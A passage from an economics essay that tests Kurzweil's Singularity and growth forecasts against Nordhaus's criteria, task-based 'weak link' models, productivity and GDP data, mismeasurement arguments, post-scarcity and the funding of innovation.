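| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Private capital since 1960: the ratio fell slowly, then levelled off | Negative |
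| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Private assets, 1960–2012: the share rose, though that of computers fell in the latest years | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Productivity accelerates in industries that use computers, because statisticians undercount the computers' improvement | Industries outside information technology, to 2014: no broad acceleration | Negative |

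The distances in the last column come from extending past trends until capital earns 80% of income or information makes up 80% of capital. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%.

An economics journal published the final version, Nordhaus (2021), under the same title. In its opening pages, which the blog Climateer Investing reprinted in *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), Nordhaus says his finding that the Singularity is not near is tentative, and he presents the tests as a source of early warning.

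A tentative conclusion seems right, since the first test matters most and its results are inconclusive. Nordhaus's estimates of σ are above one if he assumes that technical change favours neither capital nor labour, and below one if he allows it to favour one of them steadily. He also estimated how easily information capital replaces other capital. For information processing equipment, σ was 1.57 from 1929 to 2015 but only 0.71 after 2000, while for software it was still 1.25. The low recent figure for equipment fits Mason's finding that computers were losing ground in those years.

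The draft dismisses mismeasurement a little too easily. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5% of GDP. If statisticians missed productivity growth of 10% a year in those goods, the draft puts the economy-wide error at 0.025% a year. The correct product is 0.25%, which is not trivial beside measured growth of 1.0%. But it would not show that growth is accelerating unless the error had been getting larger.

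All these data end before the AI systems of the 2020s. Nordhaus saw no reason why σ should stay constant, and it probably won't, because engineers keep changing which jobs machines can do, and that affects how easily firms can replace workers with machines.

### Output limited by the tasks that remain

A 2019 model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones deals with this by dividing production into tasks. Hospital work, for example, includes reading scans, operating on patients, washing them and changing their beds. Once a machine can do a task, it can completely replace a worker at that task. But the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so a hospital that reads a million scans an hour still has to change the beds. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now applies between tasks and is below one.

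Suppose there are many equally important tasks and σ is 0.5. Output is then the harmonic mean of the amounts of work done on the tasks:

Y = 1 / (average of 1/Yᵢ)

where Yᵢ is the amount done on task i. If every task starts at one, output is one. Now let machines become infinitely productive at 80% of the tasks. Those tasks contribute zero to the average, the other 20% contribute 0.2, and output rises to 1/0.2 = 5. If the workers who used to do the automated tasks move to the others, each remaining task gets five times as much labour. Output is then 1/(0.2/5) = 25, and there it stops. More computing cannot raise it further, because the automated tasks are already holding nothing up.

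Most of the possible gain in output comes before machines become infinitely productive. If they make 80% of the tasks a hundred times as productive and nobody changes jobs, output rises to 4.8 times its starting level. All further progress at those tasks adds only another 4%.

The ceiling depends heavily on σ. For 80% automation, the general formulas give:

| σ between tasks | Rise in output if workers stay put | Rise in output if workers move to the remaining tasks |
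|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5-fold |
| 0.25 | 1.7-fold | 8.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| 0.75 | 125-fold | 625-fold |

The gain in output depends just as heavily on how many tasks still need workers. With σ at 0.5 and workers free to move to those tasks, automating 90% of tasks raises output 100-fold, and automating 99% raises it 10,000-fold.

Growth can still be rapid below such a ceiling. At 2% a year, roughly the American rate for the past 150 years, a 25-fold rise takes more than 160 years. If automation delivered it in twenty years, growth would average more than 17% a year. In the task model, growth cannot continue without limit while some human tasks remain, but whether people would notice much change in their lifetimes depends on how fast automation comes.

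Benjamin Jones and X. Liu showed in 2024 that automating new tasks raises capital's share of income, while improving the machines at tasks they already do lowers it. These effects can offset each other for a long time, which gives a reason why growth has been so steady. Quiggin had looked for a reason why the elasticity might settle near one, and this offset is a more general candidate than the difficulty of weather forecasting. It also weakens Nordhaus's use of income shares, because capital's share can stay steady even when a great deal of automation is taking place.

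In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford call the tasks "weak links", because a chain can hold no more than its weakest link. They find that machines have improved at a given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people since the mid-twentieth century. Firms automate a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, with existing machines still improving as they did, American businesses would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarizes a talk in which they credited automation with around half of all past economic growth.

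In these figures, progress comes mainly from the spread of machines to new tasks, which supports Kurzweil in one respect. Little of it comes from making machines better at a fixed set of tasks, which is what a price-performance chart measures. The estimates are rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call heroic, and they warn that the numbers may change.

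In one projection where automation continues at its historical pace, growth accelerates because automation produces more ideas, which produce more automation. But growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than they had in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that the large gains have to wait until machines can do the vast majority of tasks. In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist concludes from Jones's essay that AI can improve very quickly and still add little to growth for a decade or two.

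### Evidence from software developers

Software should be an easy case for AI, since the product is information. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched their work to records of the AI tools they used. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes to a program) by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with AI agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

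Much less reached users. According to MIT Sloan, the extra activity led to 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) puts the rise in releases at 20%, against 741% more lines of code, so the exact figure is uncertain, but releases clearly grew far less than code. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate rise in the number of new apps and no rise in total use. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25.

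With that elasticity, the limit is close. As a rough illustration, a release can be modeled as the output of two inputs, coding and everything else a developer does, such as testing and deciding what to build. With σ at 0.25, a 180% rise in coding produces a 30% rise in releases if coding has a weight of about 57%. Infinite coding would then raise releases by only 33%, so developers would already have had nearly all the benefit unless they moved their time to the other work or AI took over that work too.

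AI may well take over the work that is now the bottleneck. The study covers a period in which each generation of tools did more than the last, and an agent that tests and reviews code removes a bottleneck that a faster autocomplete would make worse. Firms may also need time to reorganize their work, and counting releases misses any improvement in their contents. The study is good evidence for weak links in 2026, but other tasks could be the weak links a few years later.

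### If machines can do every task

One reply is that the bottleneck exists only because people still do some of the tasks. Nordhaus gives the example of an aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none raises it without limit. In the task model, the ceiling of 25 came from the 20% of tasks that still needed workers, and it rises without limit as that share approaches zero. For that to happen, robots would also have to do the physical tasks, such as cooking the food and changing the beds.

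Kurzweil relies on nanotechnology for physical goods. If it lowers their prices as fast as the price of computing falls, the distinction between information and other goods disappears, and most of Nordhaus's objection no longer applies.

People might invent new tasks as fast as machines learn the old ones. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modeled this process in 2016, and their model describes the past two centuries fairly well. Nordhaus replies that superintelligent machines would automate tasks themselves, faster than people could invent new ones. His conclusion follows if the machines can learn any task, which he assumes.

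Even complete automation does not guarantee explosive growth. When machines do everything, output is Y = A × K, where A is now the annual output of a dollar's worth of machines, and capital grows at

s × A − δ

Suppose the values are ordinary: savers invest 25% of output, capital is worth three years' output (so A is a third), and 5% of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 3.3% a year. For growth to reach 30%, A would have to be 1.4, which means that machines would have to produce output equal to their own value in less than nine months. An economy that replaced every worker with an expensive robot might therefore grow at a fairly familiar rate, even though it would be very different to live in.

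For an explosion, A has to keep rising, and the natural way is for machines to do the research too. Suppose new ideas raise A according to

dA/dt = b × A^φ × K^λ

where b and λ are positive constants and φ is below one because discoveries get harder. In the version of Kurzweil's growth model with one accumulating stock, discoveries that got even slightly harder were enough to end exponential growth. Here they are not. Better machines raise output, savers turn the output into more machines, and the extra machines do more research. Provided that capital grows faster than it wears out, the growth rate of A approaches a fixed multiple of A itself. Then dA/dt is proportional to A², and A becomes infinite at a finite date. Harder discoveries only postpone it. (Research may have bottlenecks of its own, which would change the equation.)

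Several recent growth models produce explosive growth by automating the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti cite 2025 work on this possibility by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek and by Epoch AI. They also cite Benjamin Jones, who suggested that year that bottlenecks could restrain growth even after AI automates research. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* calls explosive growth by 2100, meaning growth of 30% a year, "plausible but far from certain". Such growth requires automation fast enough that capital and technology together yield increasing returns without additional workers.

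Jones and Tonetti also reach an explosion in a second projection, which assumes that the entire economy automates at the computer industry's historical pace. Incomes become infinite around 2060. An infinite result means the model has left out some limit, but the date is informative because it is fifteen years after Kurzweil's, even though the assumption is about as favorable to his thesis as possible. The explosion comes only after machines have taken over the last of the weak links.

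Critics of these projections mostly object to the dates. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks, and quotes figures from Jones and Tonetti's paper under which output is only 4% higher by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30%, compared with 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The difference comes largely from expecting automation sooner. The weak-link model cannot be used to refute that engineering forecast because it takes the pace of automation as an input.

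One kind of weak link that could remain even if machines could do everything is a physical input in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Nordhaus answers that technology can reduce the need for resources. His example is computing, where the energy used per calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. But computing is an unusually favourable case. Cooking requires heating food, and no improvement in design will cut the energy needed for that by a factor of ten trillion. Even so, the economy could grow a great deal before physical limits like these held it back.

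The other is work that buyers want a person to do, whether or not a machine could do it. Nordhaus mentions reading bedtime stories to children and choosing presidential candidates. If people regard machine-made goods as a poor substitute for such services, Baumol's mechanism applies again, this time through consumer demand. Spending moves towards the human services as everything else gets cheaper, and measured growth falls back towards the growth rate of those services, even in a country where robots have made food, houses and medicine almost free.

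## Kurzweil's growth forecast and the productivity record

Kurzweil once predicted how fast the American economy would grow, in the economics section of a January 2001 essay written at the end of a long boom. At the time, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, treated growth of about 3.5% a year as the most the economy could sustain without inflation. Kurzweil argued that it could safely grow faster because the falling cost of computing and communications was holding prices down. He expected recessions to still happen, but thought they were likely to be "shallow and short lived", partly because better information would help firms avoid piling up unsold stock.

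In the essay, Kurzweil also made the much bolder forecast that the economy's underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade. If that rate was 3.5% in 2001, it should have reached 7% in 2011, 14% in 2021 and about 20% in 2026. He mocked projections for Social Security, the US state pension, for assuming growth of only 3.5% a year over the following fifty years.

According to FAI, Kurzweil has made no numerical growth forecasts since his 2005 book, and he dropped the paragraph containing the 3.5% figure from later reprints of the essay. A website of his writings still includes that paragraph.

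### The $40 trillion

Kurzweil opened the essay by promising "you" $40 trillion, by which he meant everyone collectively. Shares were then worth about $20 trillion, and his models implied that once investors expected growth to accelerate, share prices should triple, a gain of $40 trillion.

A textbook formula for the price of a share shows what this requires:

P = D / (r − g)

D is next year's dividend, r is the annual return investors demand, and g is the annual dividend growth they expect for ever. If r is 8% and g is 5%, the share costs 33 times its dividend. If investors raise g to 7%, the price triples to 100 times the dividend. Two extra percentage points of growth would justify Kurzweil's tripling, and he was forecasting far more growth than that. If growth doubled every decade, g would soon pass 8%, and the formula would give no finite price unless r rose too.

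Kurzweil expected continuing upward pressure on share prices as people came to accept his view. Unless the growth he forecast arrived, higher prices would have made investors richer only on paper. US shares were already falling when he wrote, and they kept falling until October 2002.

### Growth since 2002

By FAI's count, the economy grew by more than 3.5% in only two calendar years between 2002 and 2024. These were 2004, when a housing bubble was beginning, and 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Kurzweil was right about the recession of 2001, which was short and mild. But the recession that began at the end of 2007 was the deepest since the Great Depression, and it came from housing and finance, which his argument about unsold goods did not cover.

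Growth did not reach 3.5% in any full year between the end of 2008 and the end of 2015, even though the Federal Reserve kept its main rate near zero throughout. This counts against one reply Kurzweil could make, that the economy could have grown 3.5% a year but the Federal Reserve held it back. He complained in the essay that high interest rates were destroying trillions of dollars of wealth.

Growth has been uneven since then. Official figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) show annual rates of 2.5% and 2.2% for the first two quarters of 2026 (*GDP Price Index*, 2026). In November the BEA raised its third-quarter estimate from 3.4% to 4.3%. Brown (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026) gives 0.2% for the last quarter of 2025, so the economy grew by about 2.3% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The economist Menzie Chinn (*Upward Revision in GDP,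 “Core GDP”*, 2026) cites a forecast that growth would slow to 2.9% in the fourth quarter.

In a January 2026 post, FAI tried to establish how much growth would count as a break from the trend. It fitted a simple statistical model to quarterly growth since late 2020 and calculated the range that should contain 99% of results. A quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would fall well outside this range, but a quarter at 5% would not. Elon Musk had forecast double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, a prediction that can be tested against the data.

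The model uses only about twenty quarters of data, so it gives a rough range. It is also much better at detecting a jump than a slow climb. If growth starts at 2% a year and doubles every decade, it takes about 23 years to reach 10%. Kling raised this problem on Econlib (2005), asking how anyone could know that the economy was on the path to much higher growth until it was almost there.

### Kling's test for 2025

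Kling proposed his own test, based on output per person in 2025. He took Kurzweil's claim that the rate of innovation doubles every decade to mean that productivity growth doubles too. Starting from 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005, growth would be 7% in the next decade and 14% in the one after that, so output per person in 2025 would be more than seven times its 2005 level. Kling set the bar lower, at a more than fivefold rise, because he reckoned that would be enough for the economy to outgrow the rising cost of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans.

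The economist Barkley Rosser objected in a comment on Econlib that faster innovation need not bring faster productivity growth if research has decreasing returns. He pointed out that the number of patents had been accelerating for decades with only minor changes in productivity growth. Rosser is probably right about the economy, but Kling's inference was a fair reading of Kurzweil, because the 2001 essay applies the ten-year doubling to economic growth itself.

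Checking the result requires figures that value both years at the same prices. The FAI post compares $44,000 per person in 2005 with $70,000 today, a ratio of 1.6, but it labels the first figure as 2009 dollars and gives no base year for the second. In BEA's series in 2017 dollars, GDP per person rose from about $54,000 in 2005 to a little under $70,000 in 2025, a ratio of about 1.3.

| Path from 2005 to 2025 | Annual growth per person | Output per person in 2025 (2005 = 1) |
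|---|---|---|
| Kling's extrapolation from Kurzweil | 7%, then 14% | 7.3 |
| Kling's threshold | 8.4% | 5.0 |
| The starting rate with no acceleration | 3.5% | 2.0 |
| Actual | 1.3% | 1.3 |

Output per person fell well short of even the path with no acceleration. Productivity grew slightly faster than output per person because an ageing population works fewer hours per head. Official growth rates imply that output per hour rose by about 36% between the end of 2007 and the end of 2025, far below Kling's threshold.

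### Kurzweil's explanation and the Facebook example

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil acknowledges that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s and that several trillion dollars of output appear to be missing. He thinks much of this output exists but that GDP leaves it out. As a student at MIT, he used an IBM 7094 that the university bought in 1963 for $3.1 million, or $30 million in 2023 dollars. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP.

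The comparison works for spending in dollars but is less convincing for real GDP, which already includes the quality adjustments that Mason criticized. Changes in official prices can change the totals substantially. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that software led the latest upward revision to investment, mainly because the government had revised its software prices.

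Kurzweil argued in 2001 that the adjustments were too small, and estimated that official figures overstated inflation by at least one percentage point a year. Adding one percentage point of growth to each year from 2005 to 2025 raises the actual ratio from 1.3 to about 1.6.

Free services are harder to account for because they have no price to adjust. Economists describe their benefit as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay and what the buyer does pay. If a person would pay $30 a month for a free map service, the surplus is $30 a month, but GDP includes only what advertisers pay.

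Kurzweil estimates the value of Facebook from the time people spend on it. In 2020, about 72% of America's 258 million adults used social media, and they spent an average of 35 minutes a day on Facebook. That comes to about 40 billion hours a year, which he values at $287 billion using the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. The same method gives more than $1 trillion for all social media in 2019, compared with $36.1 billion in advertising revenue.

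This calculation does not measure consumer surplus. Someone who gives up an hour worth $7.25 to spend it on Facebook presumably values that hour on Facebook at $7.25 or more, but the surplus is only the amount above $7.25. It may be a few cents if the alternative was watching television. By Kurzweil's method, eight hours of sleep a night for every American adult is worth about $5.5 trillion a year, even though sleep does not depend on computers.

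GDP in 2025 was nearly $70 trillion short of the level needed to pass Kling's test. Even if the full $1 trillion were a gain, it would close little of that gap.

### Could mismeasurement explain the slowdown?

In 2017 the economist Chad Syverson examined a weaker claim, that free goods hide a moderate rise in productivity growth. US productivity growth had fallen from about 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to about 1.3% afterwards, and he calculated that without the slowdown, output would have been some $3 trillion a year higher by 2015. Published estimates of the surplus from internet services were far smaller.

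Syverson also found that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much digital technology a country made or used. If unmeasured digital goods were the cause, the countries that used digital technology most should show the largest slowdowns. Mismeasurement could account for even a modest part of the missing output only if the industries that make and service digital technology had grown several times faster than the statistics show.

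Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, has tried to measure the surplus directly. He and his colleagues offered people money to go without a service for a set period, and in some experiments they held participants to their choice. The typical user wanted roughly $40 to $50 to give up Facebook for a month, or around $500 to $600 a year. Kurzweil's method gives over $1,500 a year for the same user. Brynjolfsson's group estimated that counting Facebook's benefits would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points to annual US growth.

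Some of their other results favor Kurzweil more. The typical respondent wanted about $17,500 to go a year without search engines. Multiplied by the number of American adults, that is about $4.5 trillion, more than Syverson's whole gap. But people name large sums for losing things they have organized their lives around, and most of these answers were hypothetical. People in 1960 would surely also have demanded a great deal to give up electricity or antibiotics. Like the measurement errors Nordhaus considered, these omissions affect the trend only if they have been growing, and Brynjolfsson's figures do not show whether they have.

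### The productivity J-curve

Another explanation is that the gains are delayed. Brynjolfsson, Syverson and Daniel Rock call this pattern the productivity J-curve. It applies to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing, which raise productivity only after firms retrain staff and reorganize work around them.

Suppose an insurer's 100 employees process 100,000 claims a year. The firm takes ten of them off claims for a year to clean up its records and redesign the work for an AI system. The other ninety process 90,000 claims, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the firm has built something valuable that is not counted in the statistics. The next year all 100 go back to claims and process 130,000. Measured productivity rises by 44%, which exaggerates the improvement, since part of the gain is the return on the previous year's work. On a chart, productivity dips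 and then climbs in a J shape.

The J-curve is also a theory of mismeasurement, but in this case the statistics miss investment inside firms. "The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that counting such investment connected with computers and software would have put US total factor productivity about 16% above the official level at the end of 2017. That is a substantial amount, but far too small to bring the productivity record into line with Kurzweil's 2001 forecast. The theory also fits the forecast badly because Kurzweil wrote that productivity was already reaching the steep part of its curve.

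Recent data give the theory some support. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, output rose at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours worked hardly changed. Workers' share of output also fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. A fall in this share counts in the theory's favour under Nordhaus's test of income shares.

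The evidence against an AI payoff is at least as good. The faster period began three years before ChatGPT came out, so AI cannot account for all of it. Productivity rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, no faster than the average since 2019 and well below the rates of over 3% that Kling quoted for the late 1990s. Spending on data centres also raises GDP while firms are building them, whether or not they later make anyone more productive.

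Productivity growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the long-term trend. In 2001, Kurzweil cited a quarter with 5.3% annualized growth as a sign of an explosive phase. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS 2026) reports almost the same rate, 5.2%, for the third quarter of 2025. It also raised its estimate of average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, mainly because it revised down its estimates of hours worked. That revision accounts for more than 25% of the improvement over the previous period.

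### The dilemma for the thesis

FAI's post argues that if the benefits of computing mostly stay outside GDP, as Kurzweil's explanation implies, his thesis no longer predicts that measured growth will rise. Twenty years of ordinary growth then do not count against the thesis, but a boom would not count in its favour either. This is inconsistent with Kurzweil's argument in 2001, when he offered rapid measured growth as evidence that he was right. If the benefits do enter GDP, the forecast is testable, and so far it has failed.

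His explanation also doesn't address Kling's original worry. Governments pay for Medicare by taxing transactions and incomes, and an enjoyable hour on a free app produces almost nothing to tax. FAI suggests that sellers might bring some of the hidden value into GDP by charging each customer close to the most that customer would pay. Measured output and tax revenue would rise, but customers would be worse off because the surplus would go to sellers.

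FAI also considers the possibility that better entertainment lowers output. It cites Aguiar and colleagues (2021), who found that improvements in video games and other recreational computing had led young men to work less. People could therefore enjoy themselves more each year while GDP per person grew more slowly, and a supporter of Kurzweil could call this progress. To make that claim testable, the supporter would have to name another measure in advance, such as the sum people will demand in 2030 to give up their AI systems for a month.

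## Whether abundance would end scarcity, and who would pay for further progress

Kurzweil's forecast of measured growth has failed so far, but he also promises abundance, which growth statistics capture poorly. In the introduction to his 2024 book, he expects new technologies to bring "enormous material abundance", after which people will turn to the frailties of their own biology. Even if the machines work as well as he hopes, people might still have to compete for things that machines cannot multiply. And if machines could multiply nearly everything, firms might no longer earn enough to pay for better machines.

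### What counts as scarce

Economists call a thing scarce when using it for one purpose means giving up another. It need not be rare or expensive. A nurse's time is scarce even in the best-equipped hospital, because an hour spent with one patient cannot be spent with another. A free good, such as air at sea level, is abundant enough for everyone to take as much as they want. A search engine is not a free good even though it charges no fee, because each search uses electricity and computer time that could have gone to other work.

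Designs, programs and recipes are non-rival goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others. People value positional goods, such as first place in an exam or the house with the best view in town, because others have less of them.

Non-scarcity economics is the study of how production, prices and incentives work when important goods cost almost nothing. Its best-known term, post-scarcity, has a weak sense, in which nobody lacks necessities such as food, shelter and medicine, and a strong sense, in which nobody has to ration anything, whether by price, queue or lottery. A country could achieve weak post-scarcity while its citizens still bid against each other for houses.

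In *The Singularity and Human Destiny*, Tucker (2006) introduced a set of articles in *The Futurist* by asking whether any object would still be valuable if nanotechnology could make every object. In his contribution, Kurzweil wrote that people would manufacture almost any physical product on demand, and that technology would solve hunger and poverty. This is post-scarcity in the weak sense. He did not promise the strong version, because he expected intelligence to grow only until it reached the limits of the matter and energy available for computing, and then to spread into the rest of the universe.

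Kurzweil's 2001 essay is less consistent. He imagined visitors from an advanced civilisation who would have no unmet material needs and would value only knowledge, but he also expected such a civilisation to expand outwards because it had saturated the matter nearby. A civilisation that has to travel to other stars for more matter has an unmet material need.

### Energy, computing and rank

The standard view in economics is that AI can make information and many mental services cheap without ending scarcity. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists physical resources, land, energy and human time among the things that will remain limited. Some Singularity enthusiasts expect scarcity to end. A 2013 post under the name Singularity Utopia, for example, defined post-scarcity as abundance so great that no one would need to manage or distribute anything. Frohlich (2014) objected to this view in *The One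 God Hypothesis, a Post-Singularity Scenario*, published on the same website. He argued that any mind needs a physical structure and energy to run, and that the laws of thermodynamics limit both. Enhanced people would therefore compete for them too.

Frohlich then imagines a war in which each enhanced person tries to be the last one left. He calls this speculation, and it does not follow from scarcity, which people have usually handled by trading as well as by fighting. But he is right about the physics, and the limits could matter sooner than they seem to. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much. Energy use would reach that total in about 460 years if it grew by 2% a year, and in about 35 years if it grew by 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth. More efficient machines would postpone the date, but an economy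 growing that fast would still meet physical limits within a lifetime.

A chip that runs one person's extra neurons cannot run someone else's at the same time, so computing capacity stays scarce as long as people want more of it, however many chips there are. Kurzweil's answer to the fear of deflation assumes that they always will.

Other wants may be impossible to satisfy for everyone at once. John Maynard Keynes discussed such wants in his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren". He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher, and that people might then work about fifteen hours a week. Output per person in the United States did rise more than sevenfold between 1930 and 2025, but the average private-sector job there still takes about 34 hours a week.

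Keynes noticed one reason why abundance might not end scarcity. He wrote that some needs are absolute, meaning that people feel them whatever their neighbours have, while people feel others only because satisfying them makes them superior to their neighbours. Enough food ends hunger, but growing richer doesn't end the wish to be ahead, because the neighbours are getting richer too. Keynes nevertheless expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and then give their energies to other things.

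The economist Fred Hirsch called the objects of such competition "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) and argued that growth cannot supply them to everyone. Suppose 100 houses overlook a bay and 10,000 households want one. If every household's income rises tenfold and each bids the same share of its income as before, the price rises tenfold and the same 100 households get the houses.

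Kurzweil could answer that virtual reality will give everybody a sea view. That might well satisfy people who only wanted to look at the sea, but not those who wanted a house that others could not have. There is some evidence that such people are common. *What will be scarce?* (Imas, 2026) describes an experiment in which people's willingness to pay for a product roughly doubled when they learned that others, picked at random, would be unable to get it. The buyers were anonymous, so they were not showing off. In another experiment, exclusivity added 44% to the value of human-made art prints but only 21% to the value of AI-generated ones. Both experiments studied present-day buyers, who might care less about exclusivity, or more, if they lacked nothing else.

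Contests for rank can also turn violent. In Tucker's collection, the novelist Damien Broderick warns that well-fed young men with no purpose may form gangs and fight over local status.

### Where the money would go

A June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Imas and the economist Philip Trammell started from the rule that value goes to whatever is scarce. Imas proposed that the scarce thing would be services people want from a human being, as Baumol's cost disease would suggest. He adds that people want different things as they get richer. He cites research in which Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attribute over 75% of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

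Land is another candidate. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that cheap manufactured goods will raise land rents under one condition only. In Song's model, people own a basic resource, which they can either consume directly or turn into automated goods. They also want land, whose supply is fixed. If M is the total amount of the resource and automated goods absorb an amount E of it, then

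total land rent = (β/γ) × (M − E)

where β is the weight people give to land and γ the weight they give to consuming the resource directly. Take M as 100 and the two weights as equal. If automated goods absorb 60 units, land rent is 40. If better machines cut that to 20, rent doubles to 80. But if people respond to the lower price by using three times as many automated goods, these still absorb 60 units and rent stays at 40.

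So rent rises only if total spending on automated goods falls, which depends on whether the elasticity is above or below one, the same threshold that separated Quiggin's two scenarios. Song therefore defines abundance by total spending on a good, not its unit price. The paper is an unreviewed preprint drafted largely with AI, and according to its own statement, the proofs still need a final human check. But this equation is easy to check by hand. People in the model spend β/γ times as much on land as on direct consumption of the resource, and direct consumption is whatever is left over after automated goods.

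In either case, people need money to settle who gets the land. A forum post, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, calls the common claim that money won't matter once machines can do everything "most likely completely incorrect", and it is hard to disagree.

Scarcity of goods such as land is an objection to the promised utopia, but a very weak one to the arrival of the Singularity, because none of Kurzweil's premises requires scarcity to end. Bidding for land need not slow technology either, since rent only moves money from tenants to owners, who can spend it on computers. A shortage of something computing depends on, such as energy, would be an obstacle, but Kurzweil expects the Singularity well before people reach those limits.

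### The objection that abundance removes its own funding

Kurzweil is confident that competition will keep progress going. In his 2001 essay, he recalled that sales rose whenever his speech recognition company released a slightly more intelligent product, and that Speech Systems, a rival that fell behind, went out of business. He wrote that people would have to "repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition" to stop this process. Mises Wire's *Exponential Growth or State-Powered Stagnation* agrees, and warns that governments have already begun to do so.

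Abundance might have the same effect without any help from governments. The following argument is a reconstruction that draws on economists who were writing about inventions and information in general, not about Kurzweil.

1. Technology keeps accelerating only if somebody pays to develop each new generation.
2. On Kurzweil's account, competing firms pay because they expect a profit.
3. Competition pushes the price of a product down to the cost of making one more copy.
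4. As abundance approaches, one more copy costs almost nothing, first for software and then, through nanotechnology, for physical goods.
5. Firms therefore cannot recover what they spend on development, and they stop spending it.

Kenneth Arrow described the underlying problem in a 1962 paper on the economics of invention. Once someone has discovered a piece of information, society gains most if everyone can use it for free, because an additional user adds no cost. But if it is free, nobody earns anything by discovering it. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to buy it. Arrow concluded that private firms would do too little research and that governments or other bodies outside the market would have to fund some of it.

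Paul Romer showed in 1990 that the difficulty is built into the arithmetic of competition. Let A be the stock of designs and X the bundle of workers, machines and materials, so that output is F(A, X). A firm that opens a second identical factory needs twice the workers and machines but can use the same designs:

F(A, 2X) = 2 × F(A, X)

Under perfect competition, each unit of X earns the value of what it adds to output, written ∂F/∂X. When output is proportional to X, as it is here, these payments add up to the whole of output:

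X × ∂F/∂X = F(A, X)

That leaves nothing to pay the people who produced A. In Romer's model, inventors earn a living only because patents let them charge more than a copy costs. J. Bradford DeLong and Lawrence Summers applied this reasoning to the internet economy in 2001. If firms sell information goods at the cost of one more copy, which is about zero, sales cannot cover the cost of creating them.

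### How inventors get paid anyway

Perfect competition is a textbook case, and the third premise is plainly false for new products. Customers of Kurzweil's own company paid for its newest software. According to Kurzweil, the company could sell the previous version for perhaps a quarter of the current version's price, and couldn't even give away the version before that.

An inventor can therefore profit from being ahead for a while. If development costs D, the seller earns m a month while ahead, and rivals take L months to catch up, the project pays when

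m × L > D

Suppose a system costs $1.2 billion to develop and earns $100 million a month until rivals copy it. A two-year lead brings in $2.4 billion, twice the development cost. If AI helps rivals copy the system in six months, the lead brings in only $600 million and the project loses money. But if AI also cuts the development cost to $300 million, the project again earns twice its cost. The law of accelerating returns implies that better tools make invention cheaper. They also make imitation cheaper, and the funding objection succeeds only if the cost of imitation falls faster than the cost of invention.

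Patents and trade secrets can lengthen an innovator's lead over competitors. In a 1994 survey of about 1,500 research laboratories at American manufacturers, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh found that most industries relied more on secrecy and being first than on patents, with drug companies among the exceptions. Other kinds of control may matter more for AI. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that a firm that controls computing, data or legal permissions could keep prices high even when copies cost nothing.

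Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2% of the benefits of their innovations since 1948, with nearly all the rest going to consumers. So an invention can be worth producing even if the firm captures little of its value. But his figure is an average, and we cannot infer from it what would happen if the share fell to a tenth of that.

Cheap older versions limit what a firm can charge for a new one. If last year's system is free and worth $100 a month to a customer, and this year's is worth $110, the most the seller can charge is $10, and all the funding for the next system has to come from that. If customers are satisfied with the free version, the funding stops, however impressive the new one is. This version of the objection is better because it would apply even if nobody ever copied the newest product. It is most serious for problems like Quiggin's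 weather forecasting, where the seller gets the same $10 for an ever larger computation and can continue only while the price of computing falls as fast as the computation grows.

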